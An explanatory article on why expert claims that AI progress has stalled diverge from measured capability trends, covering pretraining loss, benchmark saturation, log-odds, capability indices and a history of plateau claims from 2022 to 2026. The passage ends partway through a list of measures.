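# Why expert perceptions of AI progress diverge from measured capability trends

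## What would it mean for AI progress to stall?

A plateau claim is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) capability has stopped rising or is rising much more slowly than before. Researchers, commentators and expert panels have made such claims repeatedly since 2022. Over the same years, most measured series (quantities recorded the same way over time, such as test scores or revenue) kept rising, and several sped up.

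Two publications in November 2026 gave typically different pictures of AI progress. On the 10th, a panel of twelve experts published a five-yearly assessment of AI for Stanford University. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel wrote that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more computing power and data, was running short of good new data, and that computing power for the best models cost too much. On the 22nd, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a record of its own models going back to 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed that record for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and found that one basic measure had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Whether the panel's assessment conflicts with OpenAI's record depends on what each describes,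 and explaining that requires defining some terms.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

Developers build these models in stages. In the first and broadest, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the essay in which OpenAI released its record, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The record measures pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The pretraining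 loss is the average of these scores over every token in a text the model has not seen before. Lower is better: a model that gave "chocolate" a 10% chance scores 2.30 on that word, and a model that gave it 50% scores 0.69.

A later stage of training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and whatever led to good results is strengthened. Models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage, among other things, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trains its o-series this way on "chains of thought", the written steps between a question and its answer. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project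 guess that OpenAI starts with a model fresh out of pretraining, then trains it further on high-quality data and on problems that a computer can grade.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. It is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. ImageNet, an old and famous benchmark, is a collection of over 14 million images that a program has to identify. The best accuracy on it was 91% in 2021 and rose by a tenth of a percentage point in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). GLUE, a test of language understanding, was saturated in less than a year, according to the company Contextual AI, and the replacement meant to last longer was saturated even sooner.

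In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation more strictly. A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. If the models cluster well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation. Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error in that gap to get *R*, then computes exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error. On a test of 10,000 questions, which their formula cautiously treats as 100, scores of 92% and 90% for the best and fifth-best models give about 0.78, which they class as high saturation, while scores of 92% and 80% give practically zero. They found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. They acknowledge that, because the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, a benchmark where the top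 models cluster at 30% can look as saturated as one where they cluster at 95%.

Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores stay flat even if the models keep improving, and developers tend to stop reporting them. Several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). A missing score alone is weak evidence of saturation, since a developer may also omit a test because it is expensive to run or because the result is unflattering.

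### Six claims that share a word

"AI has plateaued" can mean any of these:

1. The best models have stopped improving.
2. The best models are improving more slowly than before.
3. One method of improving them, such as larger pretraining runs, yields less than it did.
4. Each further gain costs more than the last.
5. Ordinary users notice no difference between a new model and the old one.
6. The economy shows no effect.

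If the best models had stopped improving, every method of improving them would have stopped working. The failure of one method doesn't show that progress has stalled, because another can take over.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, come close to a pure case of progress without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their pretraining losses were roughly equal, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a single estimate of general ability based on many benchmarks. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The 22-point gap is large by comparison with the gaps between three leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI, a research group that publishes such an index, puts within two points of one another. Someone who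 tracked only pretraining would have seen no progress from GPT-4o to o3 and could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

The pattern was much the same over a longer period, with one exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the OpenAI record as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with nearly all the progress coming from later training and the move to reasoning models. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, which has about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. So a bigger pretraining run could still lower the loss even in the flat years. The record itself is in some doubt, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small body of its own code, and because it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can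 shift the figures. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is more reliable than the longer one because both models came after the change in tokens.

Other companies' models allow a rough check. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best downloadable models improved overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the closed models at the frontier. If it does, a complete halt in pretraining would slow progress considerably but not end it.

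Even the narrow claim that one method has stalled is ambiguous. Pretraining may bring no gains because larger runs no longer help, or because a company has not managed to carry out a larger run. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation without insisting that it is true. GPT-4.5 is hard to reconcile with two full years of failure, but it fits a natural limit no better, and the sudden improvement of 2026 does not fit one well either.

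The Stanford panel pointed to scarce data, which is a reason for scaling to yield less, and to costly computing power, which makes each gain more expensive. It added that AI's economic impact does not appear in macroeconomic data or company returns. These statements are compatible with continued improvement in the best models, and the panel expected the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. OpenAI's record is some evidence against the claim about scaling. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the recent gains came from more computing power and data or from better ways of using them, which can't be determined from a plot of loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power that went into each model, which would help.

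Writers easily move from one claim about a stall to another. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* begins with reports that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4 was not reliably better than GPT-4 and that larger datasets were having less effect. Within a paragraph, it raises a possible end to the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth". The headline of Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024), from about the same time, instead adds that this may not matter for some businesses, since a company can get more use out of a model that has stopped improving. Users' experience can also differ from benchmark scores in either direction. In the 2023 Stanford HAI interview, Vanessa Parli said that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers and was hard to work with.

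Forecasting a stall is different from claiming that one has already happened. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". Bengio was describing a risk, so rising scores up to that date do not refute him.

### Level, slope and scale

The level of a series is its value at one date, and its slope is how much that value changes per year. When the slope changes, the series is speeding up or slowing down. In Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the later rate, a year's worth of the earlier progress would take a little over seven weeks. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the later slope is based on a handful of points and could change as more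 are added.

AI progress has stopped if the slope of the capability trend is zero, and it has slowed if the slope has fallen. People also report a stall when the slope did not rise as much as they had hoped. Greenblatt (2025) distinguishes these cases in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but by August he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Progress had sped up, though it was disappointing relative to those arguments.

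Whether a trend's slope has changed depends on the scale of the plot. Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear scale and equal ratios on a logarithmic one. Suppose the length of task an AI model can complete (its time horizon) rises from 16 minutes to 32 and then to 48 over two equal periods. Each step adds 16 minutes, so the linear plot is a straight line. The logarithmic plot flattens, because the first step doubled the length and the second multiplied it by only 1.5. Both descriptions are correct, so two people can disagree about whether progress slowed because they are using different scales.

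Logarithms also matter for costs. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the reinforcement learning behind its model MAI-Thinking-1 as built for "log-linear climbs", which means that performance rises in a straight line when training is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In developing o3, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning improved with more computing power, as pretraining had, and used ten times more. If performance follows this pattern, each equal improvement might take ten times as much computing power as the one before. The claim that gains are getting more expensive would then be true from the start, and would be little evidence about whether progress is slowing. Performance rises steadily over time if a developer's computing power multiplies by ten at regular intervals, and the improvement slows when computing power stops growing this way.

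Percentages need their own scale because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For a score of 2% this is ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89, and for 4% it is −3.18, so going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds.

| Change in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
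| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

In log-odds, raising a success rate from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as raising it from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as raising it from 10% to 12%. Halving the failure rate when success is near 100% is as large a step as doubling the success rate when it is near 0%.

A model line that started at −4 in log-odds and gained 1 every year would score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, and 98%. Somebody who watched only the percentages would see almost nothing for two years, then a leap, then a plateau, though the rate of improvement in log-odds never changed. Real benchmarks can cross the middle of this curve quickly. The best accuracy on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI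 Index Report* (2026). In log-odds, that is a gain of about 3.6, and it left the best score less than 0.3 below the human score of 72.35%.

Some plateaus still look flat in log-odds. The rise in ImageNet accuracy from 91% to 91.1% is a gain of only 0.01 in log-odds, which is negligible. Log-odds also exaggerate chance differences between scores near 0% or 100%. On a 100-question test, a rise from 2% to 4% looks large in log-odds, but it is only two more correct answers. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the gain may be due to chance.

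### Who counts as an expert

Five groups of people have some claim to expertise about AI progress, and they look at different evidence.

Academic AI researchers judge progress mostly by published work and by models the public can use. The Stanford panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, is an example. Its members know the field's history well, but committees write slowly, and the panel's report includes the warning "This report will be out of date by the time you read it".

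Staff and leaders at AI laboratories see models before release, along with internal measurements that outsiders may never see. For example, the public could not look up OpenAI's pretraining losses until November 2026. Staff and leaders also have products to sell and competitors to consider, which affects what they disclose. Pachocki writes that publishing the losses shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

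Superforecasters are people chosen for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. They are skilled at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, but most have no special access to AI laboratories. Professionals who use AI, such as programmers or doctors, know one kind of work well enough to catch errors that a benchmark would miss, but they judge AI by the model they happen to have and the tasks they think to give it.

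Informed commentators draw on all of this evidence and argue in public, where people remember what they said before. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, recalled in Fortune (2025) how Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and others had ridiculed him for arguing that deep learning would hit a wall. He wrote that the scaling laws linking a model's size to its performance are observations that might not hold forever. He is right about that, but both he and the people who ridiculed him have reputations that depend on whether the laws hold.

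A disagreement from November 2024 shows how much views of a stall can depend on the information people have. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that a stall was predictable because "bigger is better" would eventually reach a limit. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted "There is no wall" without elaborating. Unlike Luccioni, he could see OpenAI's training losses and its unreleased reasoning models. Figures released two years later partly support both views. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its models kept improving.

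## Who has said that AI has hit a wall, and what happened next?

### Marcus in 2022

In March 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine Nautilus called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that neural networks do well where a rough answer is good enough and badly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that making them bigger would not fix this. He cited research from DeepMind and Google in which models larger than GPT-3 wrote more fluently but had gained little on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense. He was claiming that making models bigger was improving them less than it had, at least for some abilities. The title, which far more people remember, suggests more broadly that the best models were about to stop improving.

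GPT-4, a product of the scaling that Marcus doubted, came out almost exactly a year later. OpenAI reported that it scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, a gain of 1.0 in log-odds. Reasoning had clearly improved. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher on OpenAI's own test of factual accuracy, but OpenAI warned in the same report that it still made things up. The title was therefore wrong within a year, as Marcus's critics have been able to point out ever since, but he was still partly right about reliability and has been able to cite that in his defense.

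### The reports of November 2024

For the next year and a half, most of the industry expected bigger models to keep bringing improvements. In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor trace the change of mood to three news reports from the month before. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had all run into trouble with their next models. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's planned large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, beat its predecessor in tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

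Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years the best-known believer in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining, one method of improving AI, had plateaued. Marcus drew a broader conclusion from the same news, telling TIME that the field had finally "hit a wall". He conceded that he had not known when it would happen and that there had been some more progress in the meantime. TIME also pointed out that Sutskever had an interest in the matter, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had less money and computing power than its rivals and would gain if scale stopped mattering. This is a reason for some suspicion, though Sutskever was also giving up a position on which he had built his reputation, which people seldom do lightly.

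Narayanan and his two co-authors, computer scientists at Princeton known for their scepticism about AI hype, thought it premature to declare scaling over. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had nevertheless written in their *AI hype* series in June 2024 that it would run out and that the only question was when. All three took the industry's sudden reversal as a sign that its leaders' forecasts deserved little trust, whether optimistic or pessimistic. They expected the next gains to come from inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers. These gains, they thought, would be large in mathematics and programming, where there is a clear right answer to train on, and smaller elsewhere.

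On 19 December, the day before OpenAI announced o3, the programmer Simon Willison recommended the essay on his blog. Willison (2024) wrote that the lack of a convincing leap since GPT-4 suggested that more data, parameters and training time were no longer the way to make better models.

The announcement included two results that were hard to reconcile with a general stall. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to defeat memorisation, GPT-4o had scored 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, o3 reached about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower, with about 10% on FrontierMath as measured by Epoch AI and 53% on ARC-AGI at the medium setting as measured by the benchmark's organisers. OpenAI had in effect announced what the method could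 do with a very large budget, then released a smaller version to customers. The released version still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o on ARC-AGI and about five times the previous best on FrontierMath.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is more sceptical of such jumps. Leading models at first score 0 to 5% on new tests like FrontierMath, and newer models soon score above 20%, but by then developers have made the test a training goal. Large gains on tests that nobody had trained for would make a much stronger case for optimism. The objection is reasonable for FrontierMath, where a power user of ChatGPT may never notice the gain. It justifies inferring a smaller improvement from the scores, but not concluding that there was none.

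What about the narrower claim, Sutskever's? OpenAI released the model behind the first of the three reports, known internally as Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. For access through its programming interface, the company charged thirty times as much per word of input as for GPT-4o, and it withdrew that access within months. At the time outsiders could only guess how much the extra pretraining had bought. Figures that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026 now allow a better answer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives them model by model:

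| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, so losses are comparable only within a company. Comparing the index scores also requires some care, because Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings but tested OpenAI's models at their public settings.

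GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o. Its loss was 0.028 lower, more than a year's progress at the rate of that period, and its index score was 10 points higher. But o1 had already gained 15 points without any change in loss, and o3 gained even more. A developer with a fixed budget would have been foolish to spend it on pretraining in 2024. Loss in Anthropic's Sonnet line did not change between June 2024 and February 2025, and the three press reports appeared in the middle of that period. The journalists and Sutskever described the situation correctly, but those who concluded that AI itself had stalled were wrong. The companies had already found another method, and an early version of o1, which used it, had been on sale since September.

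### Three kinds of doubt in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US scientific society for AI, published a report on the future of AI research and a survey. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some of the press interpreted this as a judgment on AI progress. Futurism covered it under a headline about the industry pouring billions into a dead end.

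The survey question was whether current methods will lead to AGI. A person can consistently think that they never will and that models are improving faster than ever, so the answer doesn't imply a plateau in any of the six senses. The question is also hard to settle afterwards, because people disagree on what would count as AGI, and "current approaches" may or may not include the training of reasoning models, which had been public for six months when the report appeared. If it doesn't, then the following year's progress came partly from a new approach, which is what the majority thought necessary. The 76% figure is decent evidence of how researchers saw the limits of scaling in early 2025, but almost no evidence of how fast models were improving.

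OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and this time the doubts were about the rate of progress. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would follow if AI did not get much better than this. Critics cited a malfunction at launch in the system that chose between fast and slow modes, users who wanted GPT-4o back, and modest margins over o3 on the usual tests. Some meant that the best models were improving more slowly, and others that ordinary users could see no difference. Whether users could see a difference depended a good deal on what they were using the model for.

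People who felt let down by GPT-5 had some reason to, judging by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real programming faults. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4o solved 30.8%, o3 69.1% and GPT-5 74.9%. In log-odds, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was about 1.6 over eleven months, and the gain from o3 to GPT-5 was about 0.3 over a little less than four, or roughly half as much per month. But that slowdown covers only one company and one interval of four months. The newsletter Generative AI Art argued that the fair comparison was with GPT-4, which was two and a half years old, and GPT-5 looks like a huge step from there. Neither comparison gives the rate of progress by itself, since four months is too short to average out the luck of single releases and two and a half years is too long to reveal a recent slowdown.

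Within two weeks of GPT-5's launch, Greenblatt published a better interpretation of it than most. He had thought it possible that by August models would succeed about half the time on programming tasks that take a person eight hours. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks that take a little over two hours. He therefore moved his forecasts of full automation somewhat later, but he didn't conclude that progress had slowed.

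GPT-5 was a poor test of whether scaling still worked, though many commentators treated it as one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, with much of the effort going into the later stages of training. We could have learned little from a weak result about the effect of a bigger pretraining run, because OpenAI hadn't done one for GPT-5.

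The best models kept improving in the year after GPT-5 was released. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by the spring of 2026. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August 2026, about 25 points above o3. These figures can't by themselves rule out a slowdown, which would take a longer series of scores and a fitted slope.

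A different sort of doubt became common among researchers in the autumn of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October interview that AI agents did not yet work and that it would take about a decade to fix them. Both claims are consistent with steady improvement over that decade. But the first stopped being true of his own programming, the kind of work he knows best, within about two months. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming himself in November to giving about 80% of it to agents in December. His decade still has nine years to run, and agents that are good enough for his programming may fall well short of what he had in mind.

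Sutskever returned to the subject in an interview in November 2025, saying that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now going back to an age of research. His reasons were that models generalise far worse than people do and that a hundred times more scale would not transform them. Listeners took this as another announcement of a wall. Within days he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. A week before the interview, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, had written that the jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any his team had seen, and credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. Vinyals had a product to promote, but OpenAI's record for 2026 points the same way, so pretraining seems to have recovered at more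 than one company.

The claim with the clearest deadline came from Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University known for making models run on cheaper hardware. In December 2025 he argued that there were perhaps one or two years of scaling left. He reasoned that each equal gain in performance takes a multiple of the resources the last one took, which is practical only while chips improve quickly. By his account, chips' performance for their price had peaked around 2018, and the improvements since then were tricks that work only once, such as doing arithmetic with fewer digits. A year has passed without a stall, which counts against the one-year version of his forecast but leaves the two-year version open. But his argument assumes, as most people did at the time, that better models need much larger training runs.

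### Two Stanford reports and a reply from Anthropic

In 2026 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI hosted two reports that newspapers could present as contradictory. In April, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) stated that AI capability was not plateauing. In November, the AI100 panel wrote in "AI Goes Mainstream" that scaling was running into limits, which Constantin's headline rephrased as scaling "running out of road". The AI Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on AI, which appoints the AI100 panel.

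The Index was describing what models can do. Besides Terminal-Bench, Lynch's summary cites agents that solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024, a gain of more than 4 in log-odds. It also lists tasks that models still did badly, including reading a clock, learning from video and planning in several steps. Robots succeeded in only 12% of household tasks. Narayanan and colleagues had predicted roughly this unevenness for inference scaling, with the largest gains on tasks where a computer can check the result.

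The panel was writing about how models get better. The first of its twelve takeaways, as Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists them, is the claim about data and computing power described earlier, with the addition that these constraints are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and toward more computation at the time of answering. The second takeaway is that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development. According to the last, the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, few people had foreseen where AI would be, and if the pace holds, the next five years should surprise us as much. A panel that believed in a stall would hardly have written that. (Its remark that AI is "not yet paying its way" concerns economic returns, which can lag well behind ability.)

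The two reports do not conflict on the main question, because capability could be rising quickly even though the older way of raising it had become harder. Evidence from the weeks after the AI100 panel's report does conflict with it on a smaller question, whether the constraints were slowing anyone down in 2026. According to OpenAI's record, pretraining sped up from February, nine months before the panel's report appeared, and Raschka took this as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not plateaued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which came out ten days after the panel's report, reported the finding in its title. The panel's first takeaway fits 2024 and much of 2025 very well, and a committee that reports every five years was likely to describe conditions from a year or two before publication.

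The speed-up also has limits as evidence. METR estimated the acceleration in OpenAI's loss at between four and ten times, which is a wide range, and capability scores did not speed up to match. Radar Digital reports that researchers don't yet agree on why.

Kaplan's post of 4 December 2026 bears more directly on the panel's argument. He wrote it to answer a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories limit themselves by pretraining loss. Kaplan thought that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of using the same computing power, had dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. His main evidence was that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure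 in a single run. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, added that outsiders usually overestimate the computing power behind the company's models.

If that is right, the cost of ever larger training runs limits progress less than either Dettmers or the panel supposed, because the best models did not need such runs. The panel did expect smarter algorithms to take over, but it seems to have missed that this was already well under way. Others had noticed it. Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to OpenAI's record includes a METR employee's comment that much of the speed-up in AI research appears to come from computing efficiency, more than from the total amount of computing.

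Training runs could, however, have grown several times over since 2023 and still have stayed below 10²⁶ operations, so we cannot tell from that limit alone how much of the gain came from algorithms and how much from larger runs. Kaplan also says that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use enormous amounts of it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. If better algorithms depend partly on computing power, a shortage of chips could slow progress even if no single training run ever hit a limit, and the panel's worry about cost would still apply in a different form. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since it has been asking regulators since June to lower the thresholds at which their rules apply, and low figures for its own models help that case.

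Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published with the post, looks less dramatic than OpenAI's. 机器之心 describes it as clearly steeper in 2026, which is true compared with the flat months of 2024 and early 2025, but the change is smaller over the whole period. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for the company's strongest unreleased model in November, an annual rate of about 0.043, roughly twice the earlier rate.

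## What do indices built from many benchmarks show about the pace?

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show whether progress slowed after GPT-4 or GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and a new one is often so hard at first that every model scores near zero. A test that separated the models of 2022 is no use for comparing those of 2026. An index avoids this problem by using all the scores together to estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is.

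### How an index joins tests

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where pupils sit different papers and examiners still want to put them on one scale. In the version that Epoch uses, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The log-odds of success are *a*(*θ* − *b*), so if ability rises at a steady rate across a line of models, the log-odds also rise at a steady rate on every question. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 if *a* is 1 and by about 7.4 if *a* is 2. When *a* is 2, the range of ability over which success goes from nearly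 impossible to nearly certain is half as wide as when *a* is 1.

Suppose an old model, A, took only an easy test and scored 50%, and a new model, B, took only a hard test and scored 50%. We can't compare them from these scores alone. But a third model, C, took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If *a* is 1 and C's ability is 0, the easy test has a difficulty of −2, because the log-odds of 88% are about 2, and the hard test has a difficulty of 1, because the log-odds of 27% are about −1. A's ability is then −2 and B's is 1, and the formula predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard test and B about 95% on the easy one.

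The comparison depends heavily on C. If C's developer had trained it for the hard test and raised its score from 27% to 50%, the test's estimated difficulty would be 0, and B's lead over A would shrink from 3 units to 2. A real index has many models in C's position, so each has less effect on the result, but this doesn't help if most developers train for the same tests.

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the formula's predictions, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing *a* by that number. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index is the distance between a leading model of June 2024 and one of August 2025. To make the scores less abstract, Epoch AI also plots the score that a model at each level of the index would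 be expected to get on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* discloses that researchers at Google DeepMind, a company with a stake in the results, funded and took part in the research behind the index.

### The index since 2022

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. To cover the earlier period, Epoch extended the series back to December 2021, but it warns against relying on estimates from before 2023. Those estimates can be imprecise. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, runs from 82 to 110, which is equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the faster rate.

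A later analysis by Epoch AI divides the models by type instead of by date. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 a year for the best models of other kinds. These are some of the models that set a new record among models of their type:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
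| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Progress in this table came closest to a plateau in the year after GPT-4, when the best score rose by 0.3 points. The interval around GPT-4's score is wide enough that the true gain could have been several points, but even that would be slow. Press reports that AI progress had hit a wall came in November 2024, about half a year after scores had begun rising faster.

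Critics of GPT-5 have more support, because progress appeared to slow before its release. The best score rose by nearly 18 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3, but by only about 9 or 10 points a year from o3 to GPT-5. The slowdown may be noise, since the 2.9-point gain from o3 to GPT-5 is smaller than the width of o3's uncertainty interval. If the slowdown was real, it was temporary, because the best score rose by about 15 points a year, the average since 2024, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 ten months later.

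The intervals for the highest-scoring models have been getting wider again. Claude Fable 5's is twice as wide as o3's and covers about five months of progress. An index can place a model precisely only if some tests are neither too easy nor too hard for it, and fewer tests meet that condition for the newest models. METR had the same difficulty with its own tests. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November 2026 update.

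Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, partly to deal with uncertainty better. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for every ability and difficulty, then narrows the ranges to fit the scores. It produces many complete sets of values that are consistent with the data, so one can count how often model X beats model Y across those sets. That comparison can't be made from two separate intervals, because the errors in the two models' scores are related. If the index has misjudged a test that both models took, both scores move together, so the order of the models may be quite certain even though their intervals overlap.

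### Epoch's test for acceleration

A jump from 8 points a year to 15 could come from choosing a convenient date at which to cut the series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is a more careful test. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, beginning with GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time;
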